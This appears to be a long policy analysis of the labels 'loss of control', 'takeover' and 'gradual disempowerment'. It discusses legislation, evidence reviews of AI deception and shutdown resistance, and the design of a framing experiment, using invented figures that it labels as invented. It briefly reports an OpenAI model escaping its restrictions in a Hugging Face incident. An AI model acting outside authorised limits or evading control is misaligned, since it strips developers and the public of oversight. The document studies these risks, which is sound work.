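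None of the developers' duties depends on the bill's definition of loss of control. The duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if that system has never broken a rule, and they would be the same if the bill had used the term "system failure" instead.

The definition affects what the department would measure. Almost every AI system sometimes deviates from an instruction, so its likelihood of loss of control under this definition is close to 100 percent. A senator who received that figure might conclude that every system was about to escape, when the tests had only shown that the systems sometimes deviate from instructions. A separate figure for each of the seven behaviours would be much more informative.

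The term "loss of control" may still have helped to get the bill written by persuading the senators that AI needed federal testing, or they may have wanted testing anyway. The bill's text doesn't show which. Stix and colleagues report that a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, also includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that AI developers should identify and report, so the term now appears in rules on both sides of the Atlantic, with different consequences.

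### "Guardrails" and "human control"

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have used vaguer terms. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

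A guardrail keeps a vehicle on the road without slowing or steering it. The metaphor therefore suits a government that wants to prevent the worst accidents without holding companies back. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so Trump evidently saw no contradiction between guardrails and opposing international rules.

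"Human control" is the opposite of loss of control, and it leaves the same questions open. It could mean that an officer approves each military strike, that a company can shut down its model, or that a government can give orders to the company. Xi repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most specific commitment came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a person who approves a hundred recommendations an hour is involved and may still not be in control, so even this commitment leaves room for disagreement.

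Vague terms may have made agreement possible, because two rival governments might never have agreed on a definition as exact as the Safety Report's. But they also make it harder for officials to decide later whether a particular system breaks the agreement. The change to "super intelligence" could cause a similar problem. A promise about super intelligence covers chatbots if the term is only a new name for all AI, but it may not cover any system now in use if officials give the term its usual meaning of AI far beyond human ability.

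### How to read "weakly plausible"

In their October 2026 review of the evidence for loss of control, Uuk and colleagues judged the risk "weakly plausible". They use plausibility to describe the quality of the evidence and which way it points, and they say explicitly that it is not an estimate of probability. Many readers will probably misread "weakly plausible" as "unlikely".

They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Three researchers rated how well each study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would apply outside the laboratory. A property is "highly plausible" if high-quality evidence supports it and "weakly plausible" if low-quality evidence does. If the evidence is very low-quality, the property is "speculative" whether the evidence supports it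 or not. Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. The phrase applied to loss of control as a whole summarises those ratings, and the researchers did not calculate how the properties would combine.

Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be too risky to run, which limits how good the evidence can get. A real danger could therefore stay "weakly plausible" for years. They conclude that governments should keep paying for better tests without dismissing the risk or taking resources from risks with stronger evidence.

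The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. It rates situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, as "weakly *im*plausible". A few months after the review's search for studies ended, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identify test questions as tests. The disagreement may come partly from newer models and partly from the review's method, since its rating of situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the researchers scored the studies.

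Legislators could misuse the phrase by quoting only "weakly" if they are sceptical or only "plausible" if they are worried. The wording "Some evidence points to this risk, but most of it comes from artificial tests" would be harder to misread.

### The case for these labels

"Loss of control" names an outcome, and governments often plan for outcomes without knowing their cause. A hospital has a generator in case the power fails, whatever the reason. Stix and colleagues take the same approach to AI, recommending emergency response plans and limits on what AI systems may access. These measures would be useful whether the trouble came from misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction, so officials who disagree about whether AI can have goals could still support them.

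Another advantage of the term is that it is already used in the EU Code, in American legislation and in expert statements drafted in Singapore and Shanghai. An official who replaced it would have to explain to colleagues abroad that the new name referred to the same problem.

Incidents in 2026, such as the OpenAI model's escape in the Hugging Face incident, let speakers illustrate the labels with real-world cases of AI acting outside its limits. Before that, they often had to use laboratory experiments or hypothetical stories.

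But the incident fits some definitions of "loss of control" better than others. The model clearly did things its developer had not authorised, which is enough to meet the definition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. If OpenAI could still shut it down without unacceptable losses, it was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. If a campaigner cites the incident as a warning of human extinction without mentioning this difference, sceptics can easily reply that control was lost and the world carried on. The incident is better evidence that AI systems can get past their restrictions than that nobody could stop them afterwards.

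### The case against them

All three labels suggest that there will be a recognisable moment when things go wrong. That encourages policymakers to plan for an emergency and makes earlier decisions, such as whether to connect an AI system to a power grid or let it make payments, seem less important. Bengio and colleagues treat this kind of access and permission as a large part of the risk. People grant it deliberately, often for good commercial reasons, without feeling that they are losing control.

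The labels also suggest a single machine. "Rogue AI" does this most strongly, though the Safety Report's definition refers to "one or more" systems. An official who imagines one machine may be satisfied with one off switch, which would be of little use if thousands of copies were running in several countries. The Safety Report separates *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much. Its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, so a minister who reads that chapter alone will miss much of what other writers call gradual loss of control.

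Finally, "loss of control" implies that people have control now. Chin and colleagues think control comes in degrees, and that it is always necessary to ask who has it and over what. This is more useful than an argument they cite from Lee (2021), that humans never had control over AI and so cannot lose it. Lee's argument goes too far, because developers can retrain a model or switch it off, and it would matter a great deal if they no longer could.

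The people with the most direct control over the most advanced AI work for a handful of companies. A reliable off switch in a company's data centre would help that company keep control of its model, but it would not give a government or the public any new control. A minister who promises to "keep humans in control" should therefore be able to say who would hold that control.

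## What "gradual disempowerment" tells a policymaker

Disempowerment means losing power, so Kulveit and colleagues start by asking where ordinary people's power comes from. People use some of it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from companies and governments needing them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this kind may matter more. It is easy to overlook because every large society so far has needed its people.

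### How people could lose influence

The argument begins with work. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American economic output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would then be slower than its rivals and could lose business to them. As people earned less, they would spend less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

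A similar change could happen in culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most content. The evidence for this is thin. The main example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories made Sydney famous, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm.

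"Gradual Disempowerment" compares a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can more easily ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. The comparison is not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. AI could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

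These changes could reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, the payments would replace people's lost wages. But people would then depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need the taxes from their work.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may get richer, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

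### Another pathway called "gradual"

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different gradual pathway. She separates *decisive* risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms from AI weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. In her example, by 2040 AI has polluted public debate with false information, eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and filled homes with devices that criminals can hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response.

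Kasirzadeh's pathway builds up slowly and ends in a sudden collapse, while the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* may involve no collapse. Institutions might keep running but stop serving people. Backup power would help with the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it wouldn't help if a government no longer needed its voters.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, as small disruptions followed by a critical event, but its flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario. An official who hears that a risk is "gradual" should therefore ask whether the speaker expects it to end in a critical event.

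### The six-property check

The right-hand column again contains guesses, since nobody seems to have asked newcomers what they infer from the label.

| Property | Kulveit and colleagues | What a newcomer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | No sudden jump in AI's abilities, but no timetable either | Slow change over generations |
| Warning | Possibly misleading, because the economy may boom first | Plenty |
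| Reversibility | Effectively irreversible in the end | People can turn back at any step |
| Cause | People, companies and governments following their own incentives | Technological progress in general |
| Who can act | Governments, preferably together | Nobody in particular |
| When action stops working | Not stated, because researchers have yet to find the tipping points | Only near the end |

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that AI improves without a sudden jump and nobody seizes power. Newcomers can easily take the word to mean slow, but the paper points out that societies have changed radically "in a matter of years", for example when governments seized property or revoked rights. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed 40 of those percentage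 points between 2030 and 2040.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that nobody will understand finance, politics or science "in five or 10 or 20 years". These timescales are personal guesses, but they show ministers that at least some of the people who warn about a gradual process do not assume it must take generations.

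People may also assume that they can still reverse a gradual process late in its course. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. A labour ministry that watched only wages would see good news until shortly before the collapse. Meanwhile, people would be losing their ability to reverse the process. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and if young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, there may be nobody left with the skills to take those jobs back.

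*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar problem for armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until humans have already given up their authority. The assumption is still partly right, because Kulveit and colleagues think people can intervene now. A briefing could say that the process is reversible today but becomes harder to reverse as institutions depend less on people.

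The belief that no one is responsible is harder to judge. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to intend harm, and Kulveit and colleagues say that people and institutions could cause it simply by following local incentives. But people still make the decisions, such as when a company's board removes human oversight, a ministry automates its benefits office, or an AI company lobbies against regulation. Blaming any one of them would achieve little, because a company that held back alone might lose out to one that did not. Responsibility for fixing the problem therefore falls mainly on whoever can make rules for all the competitors at once, usually governments.

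"Disempowerment" has another meaning that could confuse officials. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "situational disempowerment" to describe a person who relies on a chatbot and ends up with a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. It describes the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural. A consumer regulator who knows only the personal meaning might ask for better-designed chatbots, which would do little about a government that no longer needs taxpayers.

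### More remedies, or too big a problem

"Gradual disempowerment" could make officials think of more remedies than "takeover" does, because it involves many ordinary areas of policy. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people's incomes and subsidise human work in important sectors. They suggest laws that could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. For democracy, they propose faster and more representative procedures, along with AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. They also want statistics on AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital, and on how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

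Competition policy is not on their list, and it could help or hurt. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power among more people. But competition creates much of the pressure to remove humans from decisions, and more competitors could increase it. An official who associates "disempowerment" with monopoly might choose a remedy that speeds up the process.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Such limits give up some of AI's economic value, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. The paper warns that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but concludes that it is "currently possible to intervene". Both can be true, because an intervention may help without stopping the process. But an official who hears only the warning could easily decide that there is no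 point in trying.

News coverage may encourage that reaction. The headline of CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* says that gradual disempowerment "may be the hardest to stop", and the story's summary quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". The head of a single ministry might reasonably wonder what to do about a problem of that size.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track and therefore to prevent. She replies that studying how harms interact would show regulators what to monitor. This is only a partial answer, because she accepts that the monitoring systems still need a lot of development and does not say where the danger thresholds lie. Her advice on institutions is more helpful, because it would at least give an energy or health regulator a place to start. She recommends central control for decisive risks,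 similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do to spot threats to the whole system.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will treat human deliberation itself as an expense and cut it. If so, neither a more striking name nor better management of officials' attention would stop governments from neglecting serious but undramatic problems, because the people whose attention was drawn to them would have little say. The argument is theoretical and concerns a future around 2049, so it is no reason to give up on today's officials.

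The label could therefore lead officials to think of more remedies but have less confidence in any of them. No experiment has tested this hypothesis.

### Drawing the pathway as a chain

A flowchart can make the problem look more manageable. The one in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* runs from widespread use of AI through lost jobs and poverty to lost autonomy. For a sudden loss of control, the paper puts most safety measures at the start, such as halting development when models come close to automating AI research. For a gradual loss of control, it puts most of them later, because general-purpose AI is useful and few people want to prevent it. These later measures involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

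Several of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals fit this chain and give government bodies definite tasks. A technology regulator could set oversight rules that limit the use of AI in sensitive work, a labour ministry could protect some human jobs with subsidies, and a finance ministry could use redistribution to keep people out of poverty.

But the chain also makes a generous basic income look like a better remedy than it is, because it implies that people lose their autonomy only by becoming poor. Relative disempowerment can happen without poverty, and a basic income could make people more dependent on the state. The paper classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, meaning that effects can feed back into their causes, but the flowchart runs in one direction. Adding an arrow from AI companies' profits to the laws that govern those companies would show policymakers that they could also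 intervene through rules on lobbying and political donations.

The paper's comparison with the Flash Crash of May 2010 could also mislead people. Automated trading, which had taken years to spread, helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, so the crash does show how a gradual change can end in a sudden event. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is a poor illustration of a loss that people may never be able to reverse.

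### Whether people would resist

The label describes something that happens to people and leaves out what they might do about it. Jedlička thinks the theories behind it have the same fault, because both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse and ignore feedback that would slow the harm. People have resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI.

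Jedlička expects AI to create one group of people who depend on it for their living and another who lose their jobs or autonomy because of it, and he sees a real possibility of conflict between them. In an extreme case, which he calls a "social singularity", the expectation of very advanced AI disrupts society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this criticism in their original paper. They discuss forces that could hold AI back, including strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and much of their argument is about why those forces would weaken. They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. On revolution, they think a state with advanced AI might predict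 unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Jedlička acknowledges this last argument but considers it a marginal part of the paper.

The disagreement is largely about timing. A government cannot use AI to suppress protests until it has the systems to do so, and strikes are most powerful while employers still need workers. The argument about security forces therefore applies mainly to the late stages of disempowerment, while Jedlička's examples resemble the early ones. Those examples also had mixed results, and he notes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

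He also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere, because the European Union, the United States and China have such different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that countries that protect human influence may fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people have the least say. That could happen, but a country that falls behind its rivals can still govern itself.

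For a policymaker, the useful part of the critique is that people can act before governments do. Unions and professional bodies could bargain over AI while their members still have leverage. Governments should also plan for unrest, which they may overlook if the label leads them to expect a slow, quiet process.

### "Surrender", "handover" or automation

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about something close to gradual disempowerment, and much of the argument was over how to describe it. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should, in many cases, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The headline on the page described a clash over "surrendering human free will".

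Mills cited remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in February. Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

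Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposed letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its original report.

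"Surrender" and "handover" suggest one large decision that a legislature could forbid, while "automating tasks" suggests thousands of small ones that regulators could judge case by case on safety and cost. Someone could therefore support a ban on "handover" and welcome "automating tasks", even if both labels referred to the same long process.

Amodei's distinction would be useful in a law, but it does not rule out gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country could keep its elections and refuse to let AI govern, yet its people could still lose influence as one task after another is automated, including policing and the drafting of laws. The rivals' statements leave the same gap, because a company can oppose a handover while selling products that replace human decisions. A policymaker who hears any of these terms should ask which decisions the speaker would give to AI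 and who could take them back.

The dispute also involved questions that the six properties do not cover. Mills reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Someone who holds that view may oppose giving authority to AI even if the process is safe and reversible.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says people in the industry expect AI to replace humans as the driving force in society because they think it is "inevitable", even if they do not think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This is one executive's impression, and no survey backs it up. If Ball is right, many of the people building AI already doubt that anyone can stop this pathway, whatever it is called. In *The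 Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) also expects governments to make much of their AI policy while dealing with one urgent problem after another. Governments could easily put off addressing a pathway for years if it never produces an emergency.

### The three labels compared

The table draws on the main takeover arguments, the International AI Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control, and the account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The last two rows are guesses about how officials would respond to the label alone.

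| | Takeover | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | Quick seizure after apparent obedience | Varies between scenarios | Step by step, with no timetable |
| Warning | Possibly none | Uncertain | Possibly hidden by prosperity |
| Reversibility | Permanent | Extremely costly or impossible | Possible now, effectively impossible in the end |
| Cause | Misaligned AI, and competition to build it | Misaligned AI, or a person who directs AI to undermine control | People and institutions following their own incentives |
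| Who can act | Probably developers and cooperating governments | Developers, deployers and governments | Governments, preferably together |
| When action stops working | Once people deploy a capable system that they wrongly trust | Not stated | Not stated |
| Remedies the label suggests | Shutdown powers, emergency plans, testing before release | Off switches, containment, rules for operators | Taxes, job protection, retraining |
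| Remedies people may overlook | Agreements not to build dangerous systems | Limits on the access that people give AI | Limits on delegating decisions, lobbying rules, early collective bargaining |

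## How to test pathway labels in an experiment

An experiment with about 11,000 members of the public could measure which remedies the labels "takeover" and "gradual disempowerment" bring to mind, and how hopeless each label makes people feel. Smaller studies could then test whether the results hold for officials. Each step in the design avoids a mistake that has weakened earlier framing research.

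### Norming the names and remedies

Before the experiment, a separate group of about 250 people should say what the names and remedies mean to them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did this for crime with a matching task. They told people that two city officials talked about crime differently, one calling it a virus and the other a beast, and asked which of five policies each official probably supported. For AI, one official would warn of a "takeover" and the other of "gradual disempowerment". People would match each official to one of six remedies:

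- emergency powers to shut down AI systems
- government safety tests before release
- an international agreement not to build the most dangerous systems
- higher taxes on AI companies' profits
- a rule that humans must approve important government decisions
- limits on lobbying by AI companies

If most people match shutdown powers to the first official, researchers can count those powers as a "takeover remedy". If people disagree about a remedy, it can stay on the list but should count for neither name. Settling this in advance stops researchers from sorting the remedies in whichever way makes the label seem to work. People's view of a remedy can change within a few years, as the dispute over neighbourhood watches showed, so the norming should be done just before the experiment.

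The same 250 people should rate how serious, familiar and natural each name sounds. The ratings matter most for the control, a plain code such as "Pathway A", which shows what people choose when the name gives them almost no information. Even a code is not neutral, because it will probably sound milder than "takeover" and some people may think the letter A means top priority. The main comparison should therefore be between the two real names.

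### Separating the name from the story

Each participant should see one of three names ("takeover", "gradual disempowerment" or "Pathway A") with a description of a sudden seizure of power, a description of a gradual loss of influence, or no description. This makes nine groups. Comparing different names with the same description shows the effect of the name, and comparing different descriptions under the same name shows the effect of the description. If researchers tested only "takeover" with the sudden description and "gradual disempowerment" with the gradual one, they could not tell whether the name or the description had caused a difference.

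"Takeover" can describe a slow process, but "gradual disempowerment" looks like a mistake above a story in which power is seized in one night. The norming group should judge whether each name fits each text. If most people reject "gradual disempowerment" for the sudden story, researchers should drop that combination and test the story only with "takeover" and the code.

Writing two descriptions that differ only in pace is also hard. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) found in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes where people think it is. If people then oppose attacking the country, they may be reacting to its location rather than its government. Researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments reviewed in the paper. In an AI experiment, people who read about a sudden seizure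 might imagine more capable AI, or an earlier date, than people who read about a gradual decline.

Dafoe and colleagues tried several solutions. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating the background details helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. Both AI descriptions should therefore give the same starting year, AI abilities and final outcome. Researchers should also include a *placebo question*, whose answer ought to be the same in every group, such as how capable the AI in the text is. If the answers differ, something other than pace may explain the choice of remedies.

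The comparison between names is easier to interpret. If "takeover" makes people imagine an earlier date, that is part of the label's effect and would happen in a real briefing too.

### What to ask, and in what order

The first questions after participants read the text should test for false inferences. Participants would mark statements from the six-property check as "true", "false" or "don't know", such as "There will be obvious signs before it is too late to act." Researchers would score the answers against the description, or against the proponents' account if participants saw no description. They could not score the group that saw only "Pathway A", because that code has no proponents and so no account to score against.

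These questions come before the remedies question because people like to be consistent. Someone who has just given most of their points to shutdown powers may say that the danger is sudden to justify the choice. But asking about warning signs first may make people think about warning when the name alone would not have. A random fifth of participants could choose remedies first to test whether the order matters much.

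Next, participants would divide 100 points among the six remedies. A fixed total makes them choose, whereas separate ratings would let them support every remedy, as many people did in the climate surveys. The six results would not be independent, however, because ten more points for shutdown powers leave ten fewer for the other remedies. Researchers should randomise the order of the list, since Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people favoured the policies listed first or last. Participants could also suggest one remedy in their own words before seeing the list, because the gaps in the crime experiments were larger with open questions.

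The question about perceived feasibility should say who would act: "How likely is it that governments working together could prevent this?" Otherwise, one person may answer about governments and another about themselves. A question about the deadline would ask participants for the last year in which action could still work, or let them choose "it is already too late" or "there is no deadline". Researchers should compare medians, because one person who answers "3000" can distort an average.

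If nearly everyone in a pilot is already very concerned about the pathway, the experiment needs a different kind of question about concern, because no label could raise the figure much. The cliff-edge and minefield experiment had this problem with urgency. Participants could instead rank the pathway among other national problems, such as crime and the cost of housing, where it could move up or down.

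### Two names at once, and two weeks later

A tenth group should see both names. Officials often hear competing terms, so an experiment that shows each person only one may exaggerate a name's effect in a real debate. The matching task already provides wording in which two officials describe the problem differently, and researchers would randomise which official speaks first. But this group can show only whether a large effect persists when people see both names. If the names produce answers 5 points apart when people see them separately, and people who see both end up in the middle, they will differ from each of the other groups by only 2.5 points, which the experiment would probably miss.

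Researchers should ask everyone the same questions about remedies, feasibility and the deadline again two weeks later, to see whether any effect has faded. The second questionnaire should refer to "the AI risk you read about two weeks ago", because repeating the name would repeat the treatment. If the groups were originally large enough to detect a 5-point gap and 70 percent of people return, the smallest detectable gap will be about 6 points. Researchers should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other, because the groups might then no longer be comparable.

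### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Researchers often remove participants who fail an attention check, because people who did not read the text cannot respond to it. This can bias the comparison if the check comes after the text, since the text may affect who passes. For example, if "gradual disempowerment" bores people, only patient readers might finish the text and pass. Researchers would then be comparing patient readers of one label with ordinary readers of the other, and patience might explain the difference in their answers.

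Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can be of any size and in either direction. They reviewed 75 experiments from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers had removed people or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have changed.

Removing participants who forget the label could shrink one group more than another. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants in their crime experiments to recall the metaphor they had read, 30 percent of "virus" readers and 42 percent of "beast" readers could not. Removing them would also have been pointless, because the metaphor influenced them about as much as it influenced those who remembered it.

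Removing people who finish quickly can cause the same problem. FrameWorks Institute removed anyone who completed its AI survey in less than a third of the median time. Participants who were shown a message had to look at it for at least 30 seconds, while the control group went straight to the questions. If FrameWorks applied one cut-off to everyone, it probably removed more people from the control group.

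A better method is to measure attention before the experiment. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, recommend giving everyone the same short passage about another policy, followed by factual questions. Researchers can then analyze attentive people separately, because the AI text cannot have affected who was attentive. The passage should be about a topic such as road repairs, since questions before an experiment can also influence people. Blackwell and colleagues note that some of these effects last for weeks. For the same reason, researchers should get participants' party and earlier views on AI from the survey company's records if possible.

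AI has also created the risk that some participants are bots. Bots that ignored the label would make its effect look smaller, while bots that answered with a language model might make it look larger, since these models tend to exaggerate the effects of experiments. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only about $22 on Pew's own panel, which selects members at random and limits how many surveys they take. The label experiment should use a panel like Pew's.

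Participants who guess an experiment's purpose seem to be less of a worry. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people what result the researchers wanted did not change the results. A label study therefore doesn't need an elaborate cover story.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest gap worth finding. If a proportion *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other gives a certain answer, the number per group is

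*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent.

To detect a difference between 50 and 55 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. For 50 and 60 percent, it gives about 385. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample, so detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 9,800 people per group. The crime experiments suggest that changing a single word produces a gap of 0 to 8 points, so 1,560 per group is a reasonable target and 385 is too few.

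Testing whether a description weakens the label's effect takes even more people, because it means measuring an *interaction*, the difference between two gaps. Each gap comes from only half of the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one gap from the other adds their variances, which doubles the total again. Detecting an interaction of 5 points therefore takes about 12,500 people, about four times the 3,120 needed to detect a simple gap of 5 points.

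A cheaper design puts more people in the groups without a description, where the name is likely to matter most.

| Name | No description | Sudden description | Gradual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Takeover" | 1,560 | 780 | 780 |
| "Gradual disempowerment" | 1,560 | 780 | 780 |
| "Pathway A" | 1,560 | 780 | 780 |

These groups contain 9,360 people, and another 1,560 see both names, for a total of 10,920. The design can detect a 5-point gap between names when people see no description, and a 5-point gap averaged over the two descriptions when they see one. It can reliably detect a difference between those two gaps only if the difference is about 7 points or more. If a name changed the answers of 5 percent of people who saw no description and of nobody who read one, the experiment would have about an even chance of detecting that the description mattered. Adding "loss of control" as a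 fourth name would require another 3,120 people.

### Choosing the main result in advance

An experiment with three names, three descriptions and many questions will probably produce at least one significant result by chance. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level and no label has any effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 percent. FrameWorks measured many outcomes and also noted "marginal" effects, which appear by chance in one comparison out of ten, although it does not usually base recommendations on them.

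*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name one main result, the difference between the two real names, each shown without a description, in the share of people who give takeover remedies more than 50 of their 100 points. It should also list which remedies count, who will be left out, and when recruitment will stop. Researchers should report all other results as secondary, with a stricter threshold for significance.

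The plan should also state the smallest effect that would matter. If researchers choose 5 points and then find a gap of 1 point with a margin of error of 3.5, they can say that the label probably makes no important difference. That is much more useful than saying that they failed to find one.

### An invented result

The figures in this example are invented. Eight hundred people read the same description of gradual disempowerment, half under the title "takeover" and half under "gradual disempowerment". The second row shows how many people thought governments had a better than even chance of preventing the problem.

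| Invented answers | "Takeover" (400 people) | "Gradual disempowerment" (400 people) | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 248 (62%) | 204 (51%) | +11 | +4 to +18 |
| Think governments could prevent it | 144 (36%) | 188 (47%) | −11 | −18 to −4 |
| Both of these | 62 (15.5%) | 82 (20.5%) | −5 | −10.3 to +0.3 |
| Gave takeover remedies more than half their points | 188 (47%) | 172 (43%) | +4 | −3 to +11 |

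The standard error of the 11-point difference in concern is √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.51 × 0.49/400), or about 3.5 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 ± 6.8 points.

A campaigner would choose "takeover" after measuring only concern, but "gradual disempowerment" after measuring only feasibility. Fewer people may be both worried and confident that governments can help when the label is "takeover", though chance could explain that gap. The last row does not rule out an effect of the label on remedies, because with only 400 people per group, the true gap could be as large as 11 points.

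Only a comparison of all 400 people in each group keeps the benefit of random assignment. Among the very concerned, 25 percent of "takeover" readers thought governments could prevent the problem, compared with 40 percent of the other readers. That 15-point gap is misleading because the name also changed who was very concerned. It added about 44 people to the very concerned, and they may have been pessimistic already.

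Both groups read the same text, so the title caused the fall in perceived feasibility. The questions about false inferences could suggest why. If "takeover" readers more often said that there would be no warning, although the text described years of warning, that mistake might have made them pessimistic. A later experiment could test this by correcting the mistake for a random half of the readers and measuring whether their confidence recovered.

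### Testing officials

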